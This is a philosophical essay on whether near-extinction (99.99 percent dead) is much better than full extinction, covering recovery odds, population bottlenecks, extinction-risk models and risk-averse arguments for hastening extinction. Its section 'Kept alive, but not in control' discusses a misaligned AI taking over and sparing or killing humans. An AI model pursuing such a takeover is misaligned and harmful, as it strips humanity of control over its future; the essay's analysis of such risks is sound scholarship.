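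Biologists have a similar difficulty with the word "extinct". In *On the Death of Species*, Finkelman discusses three meanings: a species no longer plays a part in its ecosystem, it has no living members, or the information needed to produce new members is gone. B is not an extinction in the second or third sense, though 820,000 scattered people might come close to the first. A vault of frozen embryos that outlasted everyone would prevent only the third.

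Torres, writing in *Aeon* in 2023, also holds that "humanity" and "extinction" have several equally legitimate meanings, and distinguishes the disappearance of our species from its disappearance without successors. Toby Ord, much like Bostrom, uses "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Others would think it almost as bad as C if *Homo sapiens* died out and something else replaced it.

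Finneron-Burns imagines that our successors are human minds copied onto computers, or conscious artificial intelligences. They make discoveries, enjoy art and live better than we do. If only these activities matter, the end of *Homo sapiens* would be no loss, and the philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that we should bring about our own extinction to free resources for such beings. Finneron-Burns disagrees. She thinks it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humanity to go extinct. She suggests that human bodies may matter because of the kinship we feel with our own kind, even if they don't matter from a cosmic point of view. This kinship would explain why we care who succeeds us, but it wouldn't explain why a world of flourishing successors would be no better than an empty one.

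Mogensen thinks the right definition depends on why we care about survival. Someone who wants to conserve humanity as it is will look for descendants who resemble us in mind and body, but someone who cares about the values that govern the future may accept very alien descendants, as long as their values changed for good reasons.

The choice of definition also affects where the loss of humanity's final value falls in the original comparison. If the 820,000 survivors in B live in isolated bands that can't sustain science, art or a tolerable life, humanity has already ended by Finneron-Burns's definition, and its final value is lost between A and B. That value can make C much worse than B only if the survivors in B keep, or could recover, whatever makes humanity worth preserving.

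## Could 0.01 percent of humanity rebuild?

Nobody has seen a collapse on the scale of outcome B. Estimates of what the survivors could do rely on much smaller populations in the past and on rough guesses about what the dead would leave behind. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) calls the fate of survivors "perhaps the largest and most important point of uncertainty" in its field. The survival-first claim holds only if recovery is more likely than not.

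### Thirteen doublings

To grow from 820,000 back to 8.2 billion, the population has to multiply by 10,000, which takes a little over 13 doublings. At a steady annual growth rate r, this takes about ln(10,000)/r, or 9.21/r, years.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Time to return to 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 70 years | 920 years |
| 0.07 percent | 1,000 years | 13,300 years |
| 0.05 percent | 1,400 years | 18,400 years |
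| 0.0003 percent | 250,000 years | 3.3 million years |

At one percent growth a year, each couple raises between two and three children who go on to have children themselves. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, Hanson (2007) estimates doubling times of 1,000 years for early farmers and 250,000 years for the hunter-gatherers before them. He thinks that once the surviving population could grow as fast as early farmers did, humanity would return to its present numbers and productivity within 20,000 years.

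Assuming steady growth is a simplification, because farming without industry could probably never feed 8.2 billion people. Ten doublings would take the survivors to about 840 million, roughly the world's population in the late eighteenth century. Reaching 8.2 billion would take about three more, which would probably require industry.

The main danger of slow growth is that humanity stays small for longer, and a small population is easier to wipe out. The delay itself is a lesser concern.

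### One group or thousands?

The minimum viable population is the smallest one with enough genetic diversity to sustain itself. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (Luisa Rodriguez, 2020), the most detailed study of a case like B, puts the minimum at 100 to 1,000 people. Hanson assumes that 100 would be enough if they lived close together, since groups of about 70 seem to have founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas. If the survivors were scattered and couldn't reach one another, he thinks humanity might need many thousands.

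Even a population below the minimum has a chance. Rodriguez notes that some 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. The group grew by roughly 1.5 percent a year, although the 350 lived among other people who farmed, traded and made tools.

In Rodriguez's version of B, a war with nuclear and biological weapons leaves 800,000 people alive, wrecks much of the infrastructure and temporarily cools the climate. If the survivors lived in 80,000 bands of ten, no band could last on its own. But she calculates that if the bands were spread evenly and wanted to meet, each would have to search only an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Mountains, oceans and fear of infection would make this harder, though she still thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would avoid one another for a generation.

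She also asks how fragile the groups would have to be for all of them to die out. If each of n groups independently has a probability q of dying out, the probability that they all do is q<sup>n</sup>.

| Survivors' groups | Chance that any one group dies out | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | 0.03% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | 0.02% |
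| 8 groups of 100,000 | 99% | 92% |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

The chance that the same 800,000 people leave descendants ranges from almost zero to almost 100 percent, depending on the row. Rodriguez thinks a 99 percent failure rate is too pessimistic for groups of 10,000 or more, and would put the rate at no more than 90 percent for groups of 10,000 and 80 percent for groups of 100,000.

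These results depend heavily on the groups' fates being independent. A drought in Peru wouldn't kill farmers in Tasmania, but a volcanic winter or a lingering disease could reach both. If there is a 5 percent chance of a shock that kills every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5 percent however many groups there are, which is about 150 times the figure for 800 independent groups. Rodriguez acknowledges that a shared climate, or shared shock and distrust, would link the groups' fates, but she expects so few survivors to be scattered enough that independence is a fairly safe assumption.

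Rodriguez concludes that extinction would be "fairly unlikely". She expects natural shocks to reduce the survivors to tens of thousands over the following decades, and thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 initial survivors. About one more tenfold reduction would therefore bring B to the upper end of that range. Rodriguez says she spent about an hour on each of the main questions about this case, so her conclusion is an informed first guess.

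Scattering the survivors would limit specialisation, a disadvantage the table doesn't show. Hanson stresses that people in a large society can specialise in ways that people in a small one can't. Eight hundred villages of 1,000 might be very hard to wipe out, but none of them could support a steelworks. A single connected population of 800,000 would be more likely to rebuild industry, but also less likely to escape an epidemic.

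### Food, skills and the cause of the disaster

The survivors would inherit food stored for a population 10,000 times larger. By Rodriguez's rough calculation, even the scarcest supplies could last 800,000 people for 50 years if nothing spoiled. Much of it would spoil, but she expects the rest to last well over a decade, which would give people time to learn to farm and fish.

Many survivors would already know how to farm. Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, so a random 0.01 percent of humanity would include 100,000 to 200,000 of them. But the survivors of a catastrophe wouldn't be a random sample, and people can starve in places where others live well. The members of the Franklin expedition were fit and well supplied, yet they died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did.

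Whatever killed everyone else might also still threaten the survivors. In models of a war between the United States and Russia, the Northern Hemisphere cools by 10 to 30 degrees Celsius and the Southern by 5 to 10. Rodriguez expects such a winter to last no more than a decade, and people could survive that long on stored food and fishing. A persistent pathogen or lasting damage to the climate is harder to wait out. If only one region stayed habitable, a single shock there could kill all the survivors.

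Hanson offers a way to think about how close a disaster of this size comes to killing everyone. If people were all about equally vulnerable, almost any disaster strong enough to kill 99.99 percent would kill the rest too, and B would hardly ever happen. If people differ a lot in their location, health and supplies, he suggests that deaths might follow

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

where T is the population, D is the number of deaths and S is the severity, which is roughly the number the disaster would kill if the population were unlimited. By this formula, a disaster that leaves 0.01 percent alive has a severity of 9,999 times the population. With the exponent of 0.41 that Hanson uses for war deaths, (100/820,000)<sup>0.41</sup>, or about one in 40, of the disasters that leave no more than 820,000 people would leave fewer than 100.

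This is encouraging, but it extrapolates from data on ordinary wars far beyond anything that has happened. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, objects that such curves can fail at the extremes. Hanson also applied one to earthquakes, but rock can store only so much pressure before it breaks, so no earthquake could come close to killing most of humanity.

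### Did our ancestors survive something similar?

Some geneticists think our ancestors once survived with far fewer than 820,000 people. *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (Hu et al., 2023) estimated past population sizes from the genomes of 3,154 living people. Its method, FitCoal, uses a tally called the site frequency spectrum, which records how many genetic variants occur in only one of the sampled genomes, how many in two, and so on. Past population sizes affect this tally because lines of descent, traced back in time, meet in a common ancestor sooner when there are fewer people. FitCoal calculates the tally that a possible population history would produce and searches for the history whose tally best fits the real one.

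The best-fitting model included a bottleneck from about 930,000 to 813,000 years ago, with about 1,280 breeding individuals. The New York Times (2023) quotes the team's estimate that 98.7 percent of human ancestors were lost at the start of the bottleneck.

If the bottleneck was real, it suggests that a tiny population can survive for a very long time but may not recover quickly. The population avoided extinction for 117,000 years but failed to regrow in that time, which is more than six times as long as a 10,000-fold increase would take at 0.05 percent a year. Those people had no grain stores or libraries, though they already knew how to live off the land. Geneticists can find such a history only in a line that survived, because a population that died out left nobody to sample.

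A bottleneck doesn't have to involve mass death. In *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, the Natural History Museum gives the example of the small group of *Homo sapiens* that left Africa. The DNA of non-African people shows a bottleneck because so few people made the journey.

Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, argue that the older bottleneck is probably a statistical artefact. They doubted it because Hu's team had found it in African populations but not in others, although the ancestors of these groups separated less than 100,000 years ago and should share any earlier crash. Using the program mushi, they constructed a history with only a mild decline that produced almost the same tally as the severe bottleneck. When they ran FitCoal on this tally, it inferred a sharp crash that was not in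 the history. Two other methods came close to the correct history when applied to genomes simulated from it.

Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that a model with the bottleneck fits the data worse than one without it. Both models represent our ancestors as a single mixing population, which may be wrong. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* presents evidence for two ancestral populations that separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 290,000 years ago. In a method based on a single mixing population, this kind of division can falsely appear as a change in population size.

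The original team has since defended its result, as the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported in *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations* (2026). The team checked FitCoal and mushi against ten billion simulations and found that FitCoal calculated expected tallies far more accurately. When they simulated a severe bottleneck, FitCoal detected it and mushi did not. They also reported no significant difference between African and non-African populations.

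The reply weakens Deng's test, which relied on mushi to construct the milder history. But Deng and colleagues say that attempts to find the bottleneck with other methods have also failed, and several histories can fit the same tally even when the calculation is precise. For now, the bottleneck is weak evidence about what 820,000 people could do.

### Could industry come back?

Survivors may live for thousands of years without regaining industry. Farming began independently in several places once the climate settled after the last ice age, so Rodriguez expects survivors who lost it would soon develop it again. Industry began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Some historians think the Roman Empire and Song China came close to industrialising, while others think Britain benefited from a rare combination of coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Beckstead cites the historian Joel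 Mokyr's view that if Europe hadn't developed certain scientific and industrial practices, an advanced civilisation might never have appeared anywhere.

We can't tell from one example how rare these conditions are. In a draft written in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez guesses that an industrial revolution would happen within 500 to 30,000 years of the start of farming in 90 percent of re-run histories. Her guess assuming Britain was very lucky is an average of 90,000 years, with a range up to 280,000.

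Survivors of B could scavenge metal and take old machines apart to see how they worked. Allowing for this, Rodriguez estimates that industry would return in 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions. She also assumes, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted, that natural disasters have a one-in-870,000 chance of ending humanity each year. From these figures, she puts the chance of recovery between 97 and 99.99 percent.

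That calculation allows for only one kind of failure, extinction before industry returns. It assumes that the surviving population would always rebuild industry if it lasted long enough, and that it would be no more likely to die out in a given year than its ancestors were. If industry took 280,000 years to return, the same annual risk would leave only a 72 percent chance of surviving until then.

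When Rodriguez posted the draft about two years later, she warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. She also said she now thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because global warming might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures could take hundreds of thousands of years to return to current levels. She gave no new figure, so the 97 percent is better read as her earlier, more optimistic estimate.

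Most of the coal that was easiest to reach is gone. But Rodriguez notes that one American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, double Britain's output in 1850. People could dig there without advanced technology, and charcoal could replace some coal elsewhere. The mine is in Wyoming, though, so it would be little help to survivors in New Zealand, and every year of mining before the disaster leaves less coal. Hanson thinks resource depletion would probably matter little, because economic growth doesn't seem to depend much on resources. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill puts the odds of recovering from a collapse at roughly 95 percent with accessible coal and 90 percent without it.

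**Knowledge.** Some essential skills might be lost when the last person who has them dies. Rodriguez is reassured by the world's 2.6 million libraries, about 80,000 of which are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Hanson expects books to contain little that a tiny society could use, because its people would have to start again from hunting or simple farming. He is probably right about a manual for making microchips, but a book that explains germs and crop rotation could save lives in any village. Ruins alone may not preserve a skill, since people mostly stopped making concrete for well over a thousand years while the Pantheon was still standing.

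### Would refuges help?

Refuges keep a group of people alive through a disaster so that they can help rebuild afterwards. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green call such adaptation "plan B", for use if prevention fails. In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) list isolation among the qualities a successful refuge needs.

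Beckstead is more doubtful. He argues that a refuge is worth building only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover in a way nobody outside could. Many disasters are too weak or too strong to meet these conditions. Submarine crews, more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples and Switzerland's 300,000 communal bunkers already serve some of the same purpose. Even after a social collapse, he thinks it extremely likely that more than one person in 10,000 would survive, which would be a milder outcome than B.

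In B, a refuge of 100 people would add almost nothing to a population of 820,000. Beckstead thinks it might still help by keeping skilled people, food and tools together in one well-organised place while everyone else was scattered. A refuge would matter much more in a disaster that killed everyone outside it, because it could turn C into something like a smaller B.

Who should go in a refuge depends on what it is for. Hanson suggests real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, because he cares most about keeping humanity alive and considers a delay of even 100,000 years minor by comparison. If Mokyr is right, though, a refuge full of expert foragers might save the species but never lead to another industrial society. Engineers and a library would give a better chance of rebuilding industry, provided that somebody in the refuge could also grow food.

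### What the chances multiply to

"Recovery" can mean that the survivors' descendants live on, that they rebuild industry, or that they regain a future as good as the one humanity lost. The survival-first argument needs all three, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the next. A rebuilt industrial world might be cruel, for example, or might soon destroy itself.

MacAskill (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Better Futures* when he multiplies the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value by how good its future would then be. In his example, humanity has an 80 percent chance of survival and a future only 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. He also argues that a world that had to be saved from extinction is likely to have a worse future than other worlds, because it is more likely to be badly coordinated or fragile.

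To see how this affects the value of B, suppose the future in A is worth 100 and the lack of any future in C is worth 0. The table leaves out the deaths and the delay during recovery, and it counts every failure as 0. That undervalues some failures, but it makes little difference here, because 500 million farmers lasting for 870,000 years would live about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> life-years, a tiny fraction of the 10<sup>19</sup> in Pettigrew's example. The percentages are illustrative, and each assumes that the previous stage succeeded.

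| Survivors persist | They regain industry | Their future is as good as the one lost | Value of B | Second gap divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 99% | 97 | 33 |
| 95% | 90% | 90% | 77 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 80% | 70% | 50 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 22.5 | 0.3 |

None of the figures in the third row looks especially pessimistic, but together they put B halfway between A and C. In the bottom row, B loses more than three-quarters of the future, so someone who cared only about the long term would have more than three-quarters as much reason to prevent B as to prevent extinction.

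If "much greater" in the survival-first claim means at least ten times greater, the three chances must multiply to at least about 91 percent, or roughly 97 percent each if they are equal. Rodriguez once gave 97 percent as the bottom of her range for regaining industry, but she later became more pessimistic.

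## What if the survivors' future is short or bad?

Humanity can still die out soon after it rebuilds, just as it could if the catastrophe never happened. Parfit's comparison allowed for up to a billion more years of civilisation. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think this century is very dangerous have little justification for assuming so long a future. Toby Ord, for example, puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

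Thorstad's simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century that humanity survives the same value, v, and every century the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, so that century adds (1 − r)v to the expected value of the future. It survives the first two with probability (1 − r)<sup>2</sup>, and so on:

(1 − r)v + (1 − r)<sup>2</sup>v + (1 − r)<sup>3</sup>v + … = v(1 − r)/r

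If the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century and each century survived has value v, the expected value of the future is 0.8v + 0.64v + 0.512v and so on, which adds up to 4v. The future is then worth only four centuries, even though the Earth may stay habitable for ten million. If the risk is 0.1 percent, the future is worth 999 centuries.

A billion-year future requires an extremely low risk of extinction. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calculates that even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long requires a risk of no more than about two in a million per century. At a risk of 20 percent per century, the chance of lasting even 10,000 years is about two in ten billion.

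The model also limits the value of preventing extinction this century. If the risk is 20 percent every century, eliminating it for this century raises the value of the future from 4v to 5v. If the risk is 2 percent every century, eliminating it for this century raises the value from 49v to 50v. The gain is v in both cases, because a higher risk means there is more danger to remove but also less future to protect.

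A shorter expected future can change practical estimates a great deal. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by one percent of its current level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, and by their most favourable method the programme would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20 percent per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. He estimates that the best global health programmes cost about $100 per year of life saved.

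### The model applied to A, B and C

Thorstad doesn't model catastrophes that leave survivors, so the following is an application of his model rather than his own result. Suppose the survivors in B need ten centuries to rebuild, face a 20 percent risk of extinction in each, and produce nothing worth counting until they finish. Their chance of lasting that long is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 percent. If they succeed, they have the same prospects as humanity in A:

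value of B = 0.8<sup>10</sup> × 4v ≈ 0.43v

C is worth nothing and A is worth 4v, so the first gap is about 3.6v, about eight times the second gap of about 0.43v. On these assumptions, even someone who accepts the total view should reject the survival-first claim.

Counting the people who live during the recovery makes little difference. If value is proportional to population, and the population grows steadily from 820,000 to 8.2 billion over the ten centuries, B rises only to about 0.57v.

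Thorstad also considers futures in which each century is worth more than the last. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, A rises from 4v to 20v. But if the survivors return to the same starting point and then progress at the same pace, B rises by the same factor, and the first gap is still eight times the second.

B is worth A multiplied by S, the survivors' chance of lasting through the recovery. The second gap is therefore S/(1 − S) times the first, however long the future after the recovery is. A short future undermines the survival-first claim only if the danger that shortens it also threatens the survivors while they rebuild. At a constant risk of 20 percent per century, S falls below one half if the recovery takes more than about three centuries, and the second gap is then smaller than the first.

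### Does the danger pass?

The main reply to Thorstad is that risk won't stay constant. Under what he calls the time of perils hypothesis, humanity gained the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, but will be fairly safe if it survives the next few centuries. One could also argue that the survivors of B would be safer than we are while they had no industry, since villagers can't build nuclear weapons or engineer a virus. Thorstad cites Ord's estimate that natural causes have only a one-in-10,000 chance of ending humanity in the next century.

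The table shows how these replies affect the comparison. Recovery takes ten centuries in every row, and the recovered civilisation then faces the same risks as the one in A.

| Risk per century in A and after recovery | Risk per century during recovery | A | B | Second gap divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20% | 20% | 4v | 0.43v | 0.12 |
| Always 1% | 1% | 99v | 90v | 9.5 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% | 20% | 641v | 69v | 0.12 |
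| 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% | 0.01% | 641v | 640v | 1,000 |
| Always 20% | 0.01% | 4v | 3.996v | 1,000 |
| Always 20% | 0.01% for eight centuries, then 20% for two | 4v | 2.6v | 1.8 |

A safer distant future makes A far more valuable, but the survival-first claim still fails if the survivors face a 20 percent risk throughout the recovery. The claim holds if the recovery is safe, even if humanity never becomes safe afterwards.

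But the ratio of 1,000 is too generous. Ord's estimate is for a populous world, and a volcanic winter that we could survive might kill all of a few hundred thousand people already weakened by disaster. Survivors who rebuild industry also face its dangers again before the recovery is complete. In the last row, these dangers return for the final two centuries, and the second gap is less than twice the first.

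The high ratios also reflect the model's simplifying assumption that there is no fixed end date. A perfectly safe delay therefore does not reduce the sum, because years that other people live later replace the years that the dead lose. Someone who denies that one person's life can replace another's will think the first gap is much larger than these rows suggest.

Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short, and he considers three reasons for expecting it to be:

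- **Wisdom.** Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, perhaps by becoming more united. Thorstad answers that several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's people. Uniting the world would give such a country's government at most twenty times as many people to protect, which he thinks could not reduce the risk nearly enough.
- **Wealth.** In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies gain less from extra consumption and so spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the gravest risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that countries tend to leave the cost of global safety to others.
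- **Space.** Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes. But Thorstad thinks it would do little in the near term against engineered diseases or hostile AI, which could spread between planets.

He asks how much reducing the risk is worth, and the answer depends greatly on how long the dangerous period lasts. If the risk is 20 percent per century during that period and 0.1 percent per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16v if the period lasts two centuries, but only 0.4v if it lasts twenty.

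His objections leave the time of perils hypothesis without a firm basis, but they don't show that a 20 percent risk will recur indefinitely. Predicting that it will is also bold, and a little doubt about it changes the result. Suppose someone assigns a 90 percent chance to the risk always being 20 percent and a 10 percent chance to it always being 0.1 percent, including during the recovery. A then has an expected value of about 104v and B about 99v, so the second gap is 24 times the first. If the chance of the lower risk is only 1 percent, the second gap is still almost three times the first.

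### When the long future might be terrible

In that calculation, a small chance of a very long future outweighs everything else. This would be a poor reason to value survival if a long future might be horrible, or if morality allowed us to give such small chances less weight. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) combines both doubts.

Pettigrew describes four possible futures. In the long happy future, ten billion people at a time live extraordinarily good lives for a billion years. In the long miserable one, just as many people live in unremitting pain for just as long, perhaps enslaved by a small ruling group. The third covers everything in between, such as long mediocre futures and shorter happy ones. In the fourth, humanity goes extinct within a century. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily good human life. The last column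 applies a risk-averse weighting to his figures.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00000003 |
| In between | 10<sup>11</sup> | About 99% | 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10<sup>4</sup> | 1% | 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 10 million | 0.00000015 |

By expected value, survival is clearly worth promoting, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. A donation that lowered the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and raised the other chances in proportion, would add about a billion units.

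The weights in the last column follow a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. Her theory ranks the possible results of a choice from best to worst, and uses a function R to represent a person's attitude to risk:

weight of a result = R(chance of doing at least that well) − R(chance of doing better)

If R(x) = x, each result's weight equals its probability, and the theory gives the same answer as expected value. The table uses R(x) = x<sup>1.5</sup>, which moves weight from the best results to the worst. Pettigrew considers this only moderately risk-averse. A birdwatcher with this attitude would value an even chance of seeing 100 new species or none about as highly as a guarantee of seeing 35.

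With these weights, the miserable future counts about five times as much as the happy one. The prospect of human survival then has negative value overall, so reducing the risk of extinction makes things worse. Pettigrew's risk-averse donor should instead support an imaginary Quiet End Foundation, which works to end humanity painlessly.

If B offered the same odds, the donor would rank B, as a gamble, below C and so reject part of the ranking that most people accept. But if we knew that the survivors' descendants would flourish, B would be far better than C on Pettigrew's assumptions.

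With this attitude to risk, Pettigrew's conclusion holds even if art, science and other achievements make the happy future up to 2.5 times as valuable. But the same weighting would favour reducing the risk of extinction if the miserable future had a probability of one in 30 million instead of one in 10 million. Nobody can estimate the probability of a billion years of misery accurately enough to tell these figures apart.

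Pettigrew also suggests that the conclusion may apply to people who don't mind taking risks. He imagines a climber who is roped to seven others and has to decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because someone whose choice might seriously harm other people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Many future people will probably be cautious too.

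Pettigrew doesn't recommend hastening extinction. He notes that many readers will take the conclusion as proof that something is wrong with the theory of value behind it, or with judging acts by their results, and he remains agnostic.

### Would extinction be the careful choice?

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the climbing case differently. They think the natural reason to turn back is that we shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. This principle also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the doctor doesn't know how cautious the patient generally is.

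They add that we can't simply adopt the attitudes of future people, because our choices affect who those people will be. In their example, a woman could have a child in her turbulent twenties, who would have equal chances of a very happy and a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. Or she could wait and have a different child in her thirties, who would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk would favour her having made the other choice.

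These objections apply only to the argument that everyone should be cautious on behalf of future people. Someone already risk-averse could still accept Pettigrew's first conclusion, so Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also question whether causing extinction would be a sensible way to avoid misery. People could instead work directly against permanent tyranny, factory farming or war. For any given reduction in the chance of a long miserable future, it is better to make a good future more likely than to make extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk.

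Voluntary extinction would also require everyone to stop having children, so anyone trying to end humanity would probably have to use something like war, disease or extreme global warming. An attempt to bring about C could easily bring about B instead. That could leave the survivors in a poorer and more violent world, which might make a miserable future more likely.

This is a strong reply to anyone tempted to act on Pettigrew's argument, but it doesn't show that B is better than C. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh say that early extinction might still be better than late extinction if those were the only options.

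Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also describe a case in which Buchak's theory gives a strange result. Humanity's planet and one other have a 70 percent chance of both becoming utopias, and otherwise both become dystopias. Humanity can end itself now, or first wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it reach the other planet and end civilisation there too. Suppose each utopia is worth 100, each dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0. If R(x) = x<sup>2</sup>, ending humanity now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. The theory therefore favours ending humanity now, even though waiting might let humanity stop the other planet's gamble, which the same attitude to risk rejects. They leave open whether this is a good enough reason to abandon the theory.

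### Futures between worthless and near-best

If people can make the future better without making it longer, they need to consider more than the probability of survival when deciding what to do. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi use this point against maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

In their main example, small terrorist groups have gained the ability to kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5 percent, because it would be more authoritarian and less diverse. If the future without this government is worth 100 when humanity survives, the two options compare as follows:

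- Without the government: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- With the government: 1 × 95 = 95

Following maxipok means choosing the world government, even though it does more harm than good. The extra safety adds one unit of value, but the loss of quality subtracts five.

The rule would be a reliable guide if almost every future were either near-worthless or near-best, and nothing we did could produce a future in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. They consider three ways to defend it:

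1. Any society good enough to survive might gradually become almost ideal. They reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or refuse to hear the arguments.
2. There might be a limit to how good the world can be, and a pleasant future might come close to it. But misery doesn't seem to have a similar limit, so bad futures could still vary enormously.
3. The best use of resources might be over a thousand times better than most others, which would make every other future seem almost worthless. They are unsure whether this is true, but point out that different groups might control different shares of the resources. If those who used them best controlled 40 percent, the future would be worth about 40 percent of the maximum.

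A catastrophe like B could easily produce one of these intermediate futures. Suppose the survivors are certain to rebuild, but the new civilisation is permanently 30 percent worse because it grew out of military bunkers and kept their habits of command. If A is worth 100 and C is worth 0, B is worth 70. The gap between B and C is then a little more than twice the gap between A and B. Maxipok might not distinguish between A and B, since B would count as an existential catastrophe only if the loss of potential were drastic.

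Small differences in quality matter a great deal over such long periods. In Pettigrew's billion-year example, making the future permanently 1 percent worse loses as much value as lowering the chance of recovery by one percentage point. Either loss is far greater than the loss from a thousand-year delay.

But the damage might not last. MacAskill and Assadi expect that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and that groups which settle different star systems could defend them forever. For a long time, the survivors of B would have neither advanced AI nor the means to settle other star systems, and their values could change many times in ten centuries. Their early institutions would have a permanent effect only if they strongly influenced the institutions in place when such technology returned.

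Forethought, which published the paper, also published *Better Futures*, in which MacAskill lists preventing "sub-extinction catastrophes" among the ways to steer humanity's long-term course. He argues that there may be more room to improve the quality of the future than the chance of survival. In his example, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and a future in which it survives achieves 10 percent of the best feasible value. Removing all the risk would gain 2 percent of the best feasible value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72 percent, or 36 times as much. But he thinks improving the future may also be harder than protecting it, so he considers the two similarly important.

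Defenders of maxipok can reply that a rule of thumb only has to work better than the available alternatives. MacAskill and Assadi test a much stricter version, which says that in the most important decisions, any choice that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. Bostrom's looser rule could still hold with a few exceptions. Rival governments may also find it easier to agree not to destroy the world than to agree on what values should govern it.

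Another possible reply is that most permanent mistakes would ruin nearly all of the future's value, not just 5 or 30 percent of it. Such mistakes would count as existential catastrophes, so maxipok already implies that we should avoid them. This reply is hard to assess because it depends on what is valuable and on what our descendants will do. But it doesn't show that B would be harmless. If the survivors' values were likely to ruin the future, we would have a strong reason under maxipok to prevent B.

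### Kept alive, but not in control

MacAskill and Assadi mention a case in which a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers didn't intend) takes power and creates a nearly worthless future, but conserves *Homo sapiens* "as we have done with giant pandas". This would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, even though humans survive.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about half of the people alive at the time of such a takeover would die on average, and that there would be a 25 percent chance of human extinction. He calls the subject very speculative.

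Greenblatt thinks humans might survive because keeping them alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than one billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. An AI that cared about humans only slightly might accept that. The same slight concern might not save other life on Earth, and the AI could boil the oceans while keeping humans in a shelter.

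Suppose such a shelter always held 820,000 contented people for a billion years. That would add up to 8.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> life-years, less than a hundredth of one percent of the 10<sup>19</sup> in Pettigrew's happy future. Unless the AIs' own lives or activities had great value, nearly all the loss on the total view would lie between A and this version of B. The first gap would be about 12,000 times the second, even though humanity would have survived for a billion years.

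Greenblatt therefore thinks most people in the field should do much the same things now whether extinction after a takeover is 10 percent or 90 percent likely, though the difference would matter enormously to the people alive at the time.

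## Can any future outweigh what is done to those who die?

How well humanity does after outcome B makes no difference to the people who would die in it. Each victim loses the rest of the only life they have. Even if the survivors' descendants flourish for a billion years, nobody who died gets any of that time. The people who might have lived then would never exist if everyone died, so they would not miss it. Some calculations about B leave out the deaths because they barely change the result, and many critics think this is what is wrong with those calculations.

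Three ideas lie behind this reaction, and people seldom keep them apart:

1. Only harms to actual people count, so the absence of future generations can't make extinction worse.
2. A benefit to one person doesn't make up for a harm to somebody else.
3. Some losses are so serious that no number of smaller or less likely benefits can outweigh them.

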